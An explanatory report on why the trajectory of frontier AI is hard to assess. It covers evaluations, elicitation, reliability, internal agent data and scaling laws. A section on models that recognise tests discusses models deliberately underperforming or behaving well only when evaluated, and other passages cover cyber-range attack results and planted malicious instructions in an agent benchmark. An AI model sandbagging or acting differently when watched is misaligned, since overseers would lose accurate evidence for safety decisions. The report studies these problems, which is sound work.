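# Why the trajectory of future AI systems is hard to assess when capabilities and public concern keep shifting

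## Background: what changes from one AI model to the next

Any assessment of where the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models are heading relies on evidence about current models, and that evidence quickly goes out of date. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) listed tasks that most experts agreed in February AI could not perform, including solving mathematics problems that need novel insight. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI developer Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

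According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Two organisations behind Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof, endorsed the proof the next day. The February list was a reasonable account of work published before December 2025, but it stopped being a guide to current models in under ten months. Assessments of this kind concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a model can leave the frontier without changing.

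### Three meanings of "trajectory"

People who ask where AI is heading may mean its capability, its risk or public concern about it. Capability is what a model can do with good instructions, suitable tools and enough computing power. Risk is the harm that could result, which depends on capability but also on who can access the model, what they intend and which safeguards limit them. Public concern is how worried people say they are about AI.

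Any of these can change while the others stay the same. According to GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study of when European users get new models, US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw two of its models in 2026: Fable, which had been widely available, and Mythos, which only selected organisations could use. This changed who could use the models, for harm or for anything else, but did not make either model less capable.

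Wider access can also increase risk. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves, so that anyone can download and run it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that since January 2026 the best of these open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. If closed developers stopped work tomorrow and open ones carried on, abilities that only closed models have today would probably keep reaching downloadable models for some months, and anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards fairly easily. Risk would rise even though the most capable models had not improved, and people who judge risk by record-breaking releases might not notice.

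Safeguards can make a model less risky than its capabilities alone would suggest. When the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had two OpenAI models attack a simulated company network, the models ran without the cyber safeguards that their public versions have. The success rates in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) are therefore evidence of what the models can do, but the test did not measure how far a member of the public would get with the safeguards on.

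Public concern can stay flat while AI capabilities rise. During 2025 the best models went from about 5% to about 25% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from experts in over 100 fields. Yet Bengio, Clare and Prunkl write in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that people come to see each new ability as normal, until reasoning models are "unremarkable tools used by millions daily". This is their impression, and they give no survey data for it. If they are right, a lack of alarm is poor evidence that little has changed.

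### How developers make a model

Developers build an AI model in several stages and can make improvements at any of them, so a new version number doesn't necessarily mean an entirely new model.

The first stage in building a language model is pretraining. The model is a neural network, a program with a vast number of adjustable weights. Developers feed it text from across the internet and have it predict each next piece. When a prediction is off, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After billions or trillions of examples, the network has acquired grammar, facts and some ability to reason, because all of these help it predict text. Bengio and colleagues estimate that pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and that a frontier training run costs about $500 million in computing alone. The time and expense discourage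 frequent runs, which is one reason why models arrive in steps.

A pretrained network continues text well but does not reliably follow instructions, so developers train it further. Much of this training is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Human raters are slow and expensive. A program can replace them on verifiable tasks, whose results are quick and clear to check, for example by running tests on a piece of code. The most striking gains of 2025 came in such areas, and Bengio and colleagues noted that they came largely without bigger training runs. A new generation of models therefore does not necessarily have a new pretrained network.

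Another factor is how much computing a model uses while answering. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering, and these can be short or long. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues reproduce, a model did substantially better on competition mathematics and PhD-level science questions when researchers let it work for longer, with no change to its weights. AISI accordingly plots a model's progress through a simulated cyberattack against the number of tokens (fragments of text) it has used, up to 100 million. A single score would depend on how many tokens the testers allowed.

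Finally, engineers wrap the model in software, called scaffolding, that lets it browse the web, run programs, keep notes and act on the results. An AI system built this way is called an agent if it pursues a goal over many steps with little or no human oversight. The product people use often combines several such parts. ChatGPT, for example, was the system around the model GPT-5, and it included several models, a chat interface, web access and content filters.

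### What can change after release

Once a model is on sale, its pretraining is mostly fixed, but developers can still change the model while keeping its name. They can keep fine-tuning the weights, change how long the model reasons by default, rewrite the standing instructions it receives with every request, or connect it to new tools and databases.

For six weeks in the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, complained that its work had got worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) attributes the decline to three unrelated changes to the product, while the model's weights stayed the same. On 4 March the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because the interface seemed to freeze during long spells of thinking. On 16 April it added an instruction to be less wordy, which, together with other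 changes to the instructions, hurt the quality of the code. It reversed this four days later. Although Anthropic had full access to the system, customers noticed the problems before its tests detected them. The company acknowledged that neither its own staff's use of the product nor its evaluations reproduced the problems at first.

A model's weights can also change while its name stays the same. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed "The Last Ones", a 32-step simulated attack on a small company network, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed it before. AISI then received a newer checkpoint, a later saved copy of the weights. A month after the launch, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that this checkpoint completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts and a second one, "Cooling Tower", in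 3 of 10. With only ten attempts each, the improvement on The Last Ones could be luck. But no model had completed Cooling Tower before, and Epoch AI, using other data, also found that an early internal checkpoint of Mythos Preview was much weaker than an April checkpoint, which was the one Anthropic's partner organisations received.

A claim that "Mythos Preview can do this" is therefore incomplete without the date and checkpoint and, strictly speaking, the reasoning effort, instructions and tools.

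### Measurement, extrapolation and forecast

An evaluation is any organised test of a model. Many evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Others are trials in which experts work with the model, or deliberate attempts to draw out dangerous abilities, as in AISI's cyber ranges. Every evaluation measures what a particular model did under particular conditions.

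Extrapolation extends a measured trend into the future. Bengio and colleagues report that AI agents could complete software tasks that take a person 30 minutes, with a success rate of about 80%, and that this task length had doubled roughly every seven months. If the doubling continued, agents would manage tasks of several days by 2030. That forecast depends on a steady rate, and rates do change. AISI cut its estimate of the doubling time for cyber tasks from eight months to 4.7 within one winter, and new models then exceeded even the faster rate, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. Over one year, task length grows by a factor of 2.8 at the slower rate and 5.9 at the faster one.

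A forecast states a probability that something will happen, preferably by a given date, so that people can score it afterwards. In a pilot study that Bengio and colleagues cite, specialists in AI forecasting gave a median chance of 20% that, within the next few years, AI would make as much progress in two years as it made between 2018 and 2024. Superforecasters, generalists with a strong record of prediction, said 8%. Both groups could look at the same measurements, but a forecast also requires a judgement about what those measurements imply, and the two estimates differed by more than a factor of two.

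Confusing these leads to mistakes. The February list of things AI could not do summarized measurements, and anyone who relied on it in November was using it as a forecast. Its authors had made no such prediction, and the outcomes they considered plausible for 2030 ranged from a plateau to dramatic acceleration. Loose expectations are a different problem because they are hard to check. After OpenAI's models beat AISI's hardest range at the first attempt, the institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). We can't say how wrong that expectation was, because it had neither a date nor a probability attached.

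### Frontier models in December 2026

Results on that range, Zero Energy, give a fair idea of how fast models are improving. The range took five months to build and imitates a company network with good defences. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, it has no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched in November, broke in on all 12 of its runs, taking a median of 15.4 hours and $168 in model usage. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished but needed 42.6 hours and $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI describes this as a rapid advance since April, when completing The Last Ones, a small and weakly defended network, was still notable. The results somewhat overstate the models' ability, because no defenders were at work on the network and a setup error gave the attackers extra access at the start.

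The same step took the model from never succeeding to always succeeding on one evaluation, but other tests show smaller gains. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on attacks against real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on the easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones, and neither model solved any challenge in the top, "Elite" class.

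Outsiders can test these models, but developers have for some time held stronger ones that they have not released. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Acharya and Delaney) pointed out that when GPT-5 went on sale in August 2025, OpenAI already had another model that performed at gold-medal level in the world's leading mathematics competition, and that its release was still months away. While Astra was still unreleased, OpenAI wrote that early tests were strong enough that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability, the company's label for a level of danger that calls for stronger safeguards. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that researchers at both companies had, in recent months, separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet "while testing unreleased models" (Anthropic, 2026).

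Some of the delay is unavoidable because developers need time to test a model before they sell it, and the published evidence comes even later. AISI tested a pre-release copy of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November and published the results on 1 December, about two weeks after the launch. Anyone relying on public results is therefore assessing a model that its developer may already have surpassed. It is hard for outsiders to establish how far ahead the internal models are. Bengio and colleagues count models used only inside companies among the main gaps in the evidence, because outsiders know so little about how developers build, test and safeguard them.

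## What a test score does and does not say about capability

Outsiders learn about a model mainly from its scores, and they can read the same score as a measure of performance, capability or usefulness. If a model solves 60 of 100 programming problems, the score measures the performance of that checkpoint on that test, with the tools and token budget it was given. A safety researcher usually wants to know the model's capability, the most it could do under the best conditions. An employer cares about its usefulness in real work, which also depends on how often the model fails and what it costs to find and repair the failures.

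Even performance is hard to judge from one number that combines many tests. GPT-6 Astra entered the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks, in first place with 166 points, two ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* shows the reverse order on software engineering alone, where Fable 5.1 had 167 points and Astra had 164. Someone who wanted help with programming and looked only at the overall score would have picked the weaker model for that work.

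### Elicitation, and why a score is a lower bound

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can. Testers decide how to word the instructions, which tools to supply, how many tokens the model may spend and how many attempts it gets. Even small choices can change the score. OpenAI reports that two settings raised GPT-5.6's score on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. One retained the model's earlier reasoning as a game went on, and the other turned on compaction, which condenses a long record so that the model can keep working. Neither setting changed the model's weights, so the model was already capable of the higher score before they were turned on.

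Testers can also get elicitation wrong without noticing. When Epoch AI had GPT-6 Astra run a pilot experiment on other models, Astra set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Astra then treated the blanks as a key finding about what those models could do.

A model's capability is the highest success rate it could reach under any practical test conditions. Testers try only some of those conditions, so, luck aside, their best score is a lower bound, and the model's capability may be much higher. If a model breaks into a simulated network, testers know it can do so, but if it fails, they know only that it failed with the instructions, tools and budget they gave it. Showing that a model lacks a dangerous ability is therefore harder than showing that it has one, because it requires arguing that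 nobody else could get better results from it.

A test score is a lower bound on a model's capability only if its successes are genuine. Training data sometimes contains test questions, and a remembered answer raises the score without showing that the model has the skill. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin raises this objection to a widely used set of software tasks from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR drew most of these tasks from a larger collection, and it acknowledges that about a third of the tasks in that collection have public solutions. Scores on tasks like these may overstate capability as well as understate it.

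### Models that can tell a test from real use

The argument above also assumes that the model is trying. Some models can now detect that they are being tested, and such a model could in principle do worse on purpose, for instance where a high score would lead to restrictions. The score would still be a lower bound on its capability, but a much less informative one. If a model still fails after skilled testers have spent weeks on better prompts and larger budgets, the most likely explanation is normally that it can't do the task. That inference is weaker if the model may be holding back.

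Tests of conduct have a worse problem, because their results do not set any bound on how a model behaves outside the test. If a model behaves well when it recognises a test, we may learn little about what it would do elsewhere.

Evidence that models can recognise tests has built up over two years. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models a mix of transcripts from tests and real use. The best models sorted them far better than chance, though not as well as people did. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 said that models were distinguishing tests from deployment more often. *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, published later in 2026 by an OpenAI researcher, argues that evaluators are losing the ability to see how models act when the models believe nobody is watching, and that future experiments "will tell us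 almost nothing new" about unconstrained behaviour.

That is one insider's judgement, and it goes beyond what the experiments showed. A model that sorts transcripts correctly does not necessarily change its answers when it recognises a test. On an ordinary mathematics or programming benchmark, there is no obvious reason for such a model to do badly, since developers train models to score well on these benchmarks. The doubt is greatest for tests of dangerous abilities and tests of behaviour, which safety decisions rely on.

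### A model's ceiling and its floor

Good elicitation shows the best a model can do, but much real work depends on the worst it is likely to do, which has to be measured separately. If a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each independent try, its chance of succeeding at least once in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and its chance of succeeding every time is p^k. With p at 90% and five tries, the model has a 99.999% chance of succeeding at least once but only a 59% chance of succeeding all five times.

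In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google tested whether models can consistently answer questions that people find easy. They collected 544 questions, starting from ones that some model had already got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question. The most reliable model, from one of Google's rivals, reached 92.4%, according to *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026). Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less there than with text.

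The exam probably makes models look worse than a random sample of easy questions would, because its questions began as known failures. But Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* found a similar pattern in agents. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy climbed steadily while reliability improved only a little. Reliability improved moderately in highly structured settings and hardly at all on open-ended tasks.

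Whether a system's best or worst performance matters more depends on the use. A criminal who can attack a network a hundred times needs only one success, so the system's best performance is the better guide to that risk. Its worst performance matters more to a payroll department, which needs correct results every time.

### Trials on real work

Most benchmarks consist of verifiable tasks, and reinforcement learning also works best on these. Developers therefore improve models most at work that is easiest to measure, and scores rise faster than ability at work where success is vaguely defined or slow to confirm, such as choosing a research direction. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR included some tasks of this second kind in its November 2026 tests, where models designed evaluations for METR staff, who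 considered none of them useful.

Epoch AI tried to measure the gap by testing six models on 11 realistic tasks from its own staff's jobs, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It graded the results by the standards it applies to employees, with 100% meaning that it could hand the task over to the model. The top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

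Hong and colleagues warn against reading this score as 65% of the way to automation. The models may have earned the easier points, and Epoch would have rejected every output or sent it back for revision. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that require judgement or picking up a pattern from examples. Given many samples of Epoch's house style, Fable 5.1 still produced a cluttered graphic, while a human designer drew a clean one. In a later round, Epoch tried newer models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the employee standard, although those two now led the ECI.

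Eleven tasks from one research group are a small sample, and the way they were chosen lowers the result. Epoch dropped a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and staff now partly automate that step. If testers drop every task the models master, "no task meets the standard" will stay true for a long time, even as the models become able to take over more work.

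The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects from 23 fields. An agent gets credit for a project only if its result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5%. According to a reader's comment below Hong and colleagues' article, 45.6% of the failures fell short of professional quality and another 35.7% were incomplete or malformed. In November 2026, Anthropic reported scores of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

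Part of that leap comes from the scoring rule, which gives no partial credit. A model can improve a great deal before its score moves, and then pass many projects within a year. Under this rule, the outputs that earned 65% at Epoch would have earned zero. But these were projects that clients had paid for, and in 13 months the best agents went from matching a professional on one in forty projects to two in five. Benchmarks have other flaws, but this result doesn't fit the idea that progress is limited to tidy tasks that a machine can check.

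AI agents still fail at small chores surprisingly often. ShellBench has 100 everyday tasks, such as reconciling expenses or answering a long email thread, in workspaces full of old records, receipts and, in some cases, planted malicious instructions. *Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in Ten Everyday Tasks* (Faisal, 2026) reports 53,100 graded runs with 12 models, each tested in five kinds of scaffolding. GPT-6 Astra did best, completing 62.5% of the tasks. Across all models, 15.7% of attempts failed at least one safety check. *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that the requests were short, as they are in an office. Some of the failures may therefore reflect thin instructions more than a lack of skill, but that hardly matters to an employer, whose staff will write short requests too.

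### What OpenAI's researchers hand over to agents

Developers can see how agents perform on their own staff's work, which outside testers can't. OpenAI published data on this on 18 November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). In October, agents completed, without anyone stepping in, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The subtitle refers to how uneven the results were across types of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded unaided at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs for problems but only 25% of jobs writing code for running and serving models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

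These figures depend on two estimates. In its first report of this kind, in September, OpenAI explained that an AI classifier judges from the sessions whether the agent succeeded, and that task length is an estimate of how long a person would have needed. The company left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain. It has since updated the method, but no one timed a human doing the same tasks.

The September report also announced that OpenAI had built an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with a 35% success rate on tasks of less than a day, because that rate measures what the system does alone. Over the six months before September, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

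Agents that fail at most long tasks can still be very useful. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports a survey of 101 people at the company. Asked a hypothetical question, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. Staff also complained of "AI slop" and criticised the agents' research judgement. Yet median use per researcher came to $2,400 a day at list prices, which suggests that checking and repairing an agent's work often costs less than doing it from scratch.

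### Do benchmarks overstate ability at real work?

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam says he thinks that these data discredit the best-known charts of AI progress. The charts show METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability. Naam converts models' ECI scores into time horizons and compares them with the internal figures that OpenAI and Google report. At 80% success, the benchmark-based estimate is 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. His estimate for the frontier on 1 September is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure, so OpenAI's figure is therefore about 12 minutes.

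One reason he gives for the gap is that benchmarks need tasks a machine can mark as right or wrong, and these tend to be less messy than real work. He adds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than projected in the charts.

The reason he gives holds up well against Epoch's trial and METR's own data. METR rated its tasks for messiness, and Witkin points out that no model in the original study scored above 30% on the messier half. Benjamin Todd replies that models improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy tasks. If so, messiness delays when a model can do a given job but doesn't slow the rate of improvement.

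The size of the gap is much less certain. Some of it may come from differences in how well the people being timed know the work. METR timed people who were new to the tasks, and on issues from its own code, its engineers were 5 to 18 times faster than such newcomers. A task that takes a newcomer ten hours might then take an insider between half an hour and two hours. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the company's systems, this difference alone could account for a good part of the 33-fold gap.

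Naam's choice of an 80% success rate also matters because it gives some force to the objection about impossible tasks, one of three he lists in an addendum. METR timed most of its original tasks from people's successful attempts and estimated the length of the rest, so somebody has done most of them. Nobody has checked whether the jobs OpenAI's staff hand over can be done. An idea may not work, or a file may be missing. Suppose 15% of the jobs are impossible. An agent would then need to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. If 20% are impossible, even a perfect agent could do no better than 80%, and its measured horizon would be tiny. The true share is unknown, but the 80% horizon is very sensitive to it, much more so than the 50% horizon.

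A rough calculation from OpenAI's published figures shows how much the trend depends on the success rate chosen. It assumes that the odds of success fall by the same factor each time a task doubles in length, and that typical tasks take about three hours in the shorter band and six in the longer. The task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time then barely rose, from about 13 minutes in March to 16 in October, which is close to Naam's figure. The length at which they succeed half the time rose from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling every five months, roughly the pace of the benchmark charts. Two data points can't support precise numbers, especially at 80%, which lies far outside both bands. Still, Naam's claim that real-world progress is far slower than forecast appears to hold for near-dependable work but not for work that succeeds half the time.

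The sample of tasks is another weakness, and it can bias the result in either direction. Staff presumably delegate tasks they expect an agent to manage, which makes agents look better than they would on all of a researcher's work. As agents improve, staff also give them harder tasks, which holds down the measured success rate. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate. Choosing manageable tasks would strengthen Naam's point about the level, since the true internal horizon for all research work would be even shorter, but the shift to harder tasks undermines his point about growth.

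Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead, and it has not published comparable data. The Rundown AI reports that Anthropic found Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. But "leading" means doing most of a task under supervision, and Claude supplied some of the ratings. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the two companies sped up at different times, with OpenAI's models starting to improve about twice as fast in 2024 and Anthropic's only in late 2025. But Grendel1209 (2026) argues in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that the two companies' best models are close enough for OpenAI's data to count as evidence about Anthropic too.

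Results from outside tests support the second view. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied on Epoch's tasks, and on the Remote Labor Index Fable 5.2 scored about twice as high as Astra, an older model. That lead is valuable but far smaller than 33-fold, and Google's internal figure is close to OpenAI's. Differences between companies are therefore unlikely to explain most of the gap, though only data from Anthropic could settle the question.

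## Predicting abilities from the scale of training

A developer about to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run wants to know how good the model will be. The developer cannot test a model that does not exist yet, but a short formula gives a fair estimate of its pretraining loss, which measures how badly a network predicts text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate the loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the network the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The error on that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, so 50% gives an error of 0.69, 10% gives 2.30 and 100% gives zero. The loss, also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity, is the average error over all the tokens in the test text.

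### A formula for the loss

Formulas that predict loss from a model's size, data and computing are called scaling laws. The best known comes from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here L is the predicted loss, N is the network's number of parameters (adjustable weights), and D is the number of tokens in its training data. E is the loss with an infinitely large network and unlimited data, which isn't zero because text can't be predicted perfectly. The other two terms are penalties for a finite network and finite data. A and B set the size of these penalties, and the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and chose the five constants that best matched the observed losses, using a method that stops a few odd runs from dominating the fit.

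The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. For a network with 70 billion parameters (N) trained on 1.4 trillion tokens (D), the size penalty is 0.08 and the data penalty 0.16, so the predicted loss is about 1.94. With ten times as many parameters and ten times as much data, the penalties shrink to 0.04 and 0.09 and the loss falls to about 1.81. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so the second network needs a hundred times as much computing. Its loss is only 6% lower, although the part of the loss that developers can reduce is halved.

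In 2024 Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed the data from a figure in the original paper, found that the formula's published constants fitted it poorly, and estimated new ones. They put E, the formula's lower limit on loss for any network, at about 1.82. The original constants give the larger network a loss of 1.81, which is below that limit. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) argues more broadly that this type of formula often fits much worse than other methods and lacks theoretical support.

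A fitted law also holds only for one way of building models. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined public model designs and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data cut the computing needed for a given benchmark score by a factor of 12.0, and better designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. Their largest runs used 10^19 operations, a tiny fraction of what a frontier model needs, so the factors may differ at full scale. But a law fitted to models built with 2019 methods would have mispredicted the performance of a 2025 model with the same N and D.

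### Why a predictable loss does not give predictable abilities

The loss is an average over all kinds of text, and a particular ability may affect very little of that text. Suppose that one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and that the probability a network gives to the right answer rises from 1% to 100%. The network has learned arithmetic, but its average loss has fallen by less than 0.0005, which is too little to notice in a loss of 1.94.

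Most useful tasks also take many steps, and one mistake can ruin the result. If a model gets each step of a ten-step task right 50% of the time, it completes the whole task 0.1% of the time. At 70% per step it succeeds 3% of the time, at 90% it succeeds 35% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 90% of the time. A model that improved steadily from 50% to 70% per step would still look useless on this task, though further improvement to 99% would let it succeed most of the time. A forecaster who saw only the early models' overall success rates would have almost nothing to extrapolate from.

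### The dispute over emergent abilities

A dispute over such jumps began in 2022. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it could not have been predicted by extrapolating the smaller models' results. In one of their examples, small versions of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, scored close to zero on arithmetic problems such as adding three-digit numbers, and performance then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters.

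Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 with *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, arguing that many of the jumps came from the researchers' choice of metric. The usual score for arithmetic gives no credit for an answer with one wrong digit. When Schaeffer's team instead counted the wrong tokens, the GPT-3 models improved gradually with size. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, over 92% of the reported emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, both all-or-nothing.

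This is good evidence that nothing changed suddenly in the models, at least in those cases, but it is less helpful to forecasters. The all-or-nothing metric is often the one that matters, since a program with one wrong character may not run at all. A gradual metric gives earlier warning, because the rise from 50% to 70% success per step is visible long before models can complete the whole task. But testers can use that warning only if they have thought of the task, divided it into steps and learned how success on the steps combines.

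Schaeffer returned to the problem in 2024 with other colleagues, in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* ("Downstream" refers to tasks other than predicting text.) They studied multiple-choice tests, where the difficulty of prediction can't come from a task having many steps. A model's choice depends on the probabilities it gives to both the right answer and the wrong ones. A model that gives the right answer 30% scores a point if no other option has more than 20%, but scores nothing if a single wrong option has 35%. Scaling laws predict how probability on correct text grows, but forecasting the score also requires predicting how the remaining probability is divided among the specific wrong options. Each conversion, from loss to probability to a mark of right or wrong, weakened the link with scale.

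### Predicting task scores since 2025

More recent work has had some success by predicting something closer to the task. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) fits Hoffmann's formula separately to each benchmark, using the loss on that benchmark's own text instead of general text. An arithmetic benchmark contains only arithmetic, so its loss isn't averaged with the loss on other kinds of text. Forecasters still have to predict how many answers a model will get right from its loss. As the title indicates, the results also depend on which training data the developers select, so someone who doesn't know the data can't make these predictions.

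Broad averages of many benchmarks are easier to predict than single abilities. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. A linear formula based on the pretrained network's loss and the release date accounted for 90% of the variation in their ECI scores. At equal loss, the formula predicts about 6.9 more points for a model released a year later. That is 52% of the yearly improvement in the best open-weight models, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%.

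Loss still carried a lot of information about these models, but about half of their progress came from other sources. Ivanov describes a fit to known models, which is easier than forecasting new ones, and doubts that the figure necessarily applies to closed models. A safety team also can't determine from an index score whether the next model will be able to break into a hardened network.

### Improvement after pretraining

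Much of the progress that loss does not measure comes from reinforcement learning, which follows pretraining. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that loss is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining but does not depend on reinforcement learning.

Models with nearly the same pretraining loss can differ widely in ability. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's GPT-4o with the reasoning models o1 and o3. All three have a loss between 0.902 and 0.904, but they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the ECI. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss, about 0.876, but scored only 137. Ranking these models by pretraining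 loss would therefore have placed o3, the highest scorer, below GPT-4.5.

Kaplan concludes that loss, like test scores, tends to give a lower bound on capability but no upper bound. Later training or a better scaffold may get more capability out of the same pretrained network.

The amount of computing a model uses while answering is another variable. When OpenAI introduced o1, it published two charts of the model's accuracy on a mathematics competition, one against computing used in training and the other against computing used while answering. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* warns that many people misread the results. The horizontal axes are logarithmic, so a straight line means that each equal gain in accuracy multiplies the computing required. A developer can therefore raise a model's score without a bigger network, but the computing needed climbs steeply. Forecasters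 can no longer predict how well a model will do from N and D alone, because its performance also depends on how much its users will pay per question.

Even the size of a training run is often unknown to outsiders. According to Faisal, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, far fewer than outsiders had estimated. Predictions based on those estimates therefore assumed too much computation.

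### What an outsider could infer from OpenAI's unreleased model

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published its internal loss measurements, giving outsiders an unusual chance to try predicting abilities from the scale of training. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which presented the measurements, argues that developers should use loss to compare models and inform shared safety standards. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, regards pretraining as the main source of a model's intelligence, which other methods mostly harness. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same code from OpenAI's codebase, which they had not seen in training. The data also include one unreleased model.

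*OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026), an article in the Taiwanese newspaper Liberty Times (自由時報), gives four of the values. The last column of the table below converts each loss into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gave to the correct next token.

| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.986 | 37% |
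| GPT-4 | 0.913 | 40% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 47% |
| Unreleased model | 0.732 | 48% |

An outsider can be fairly confident that the unreleased network predicts OpenAI's code better than any model the company sells. How far ahead it is in time depends on the rate of progress used. Cotra and Denain, who work at METR, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. The gap of 0.029 between the last two models equals 16 months of progress at the old rate but only about ten weeks at the new one.

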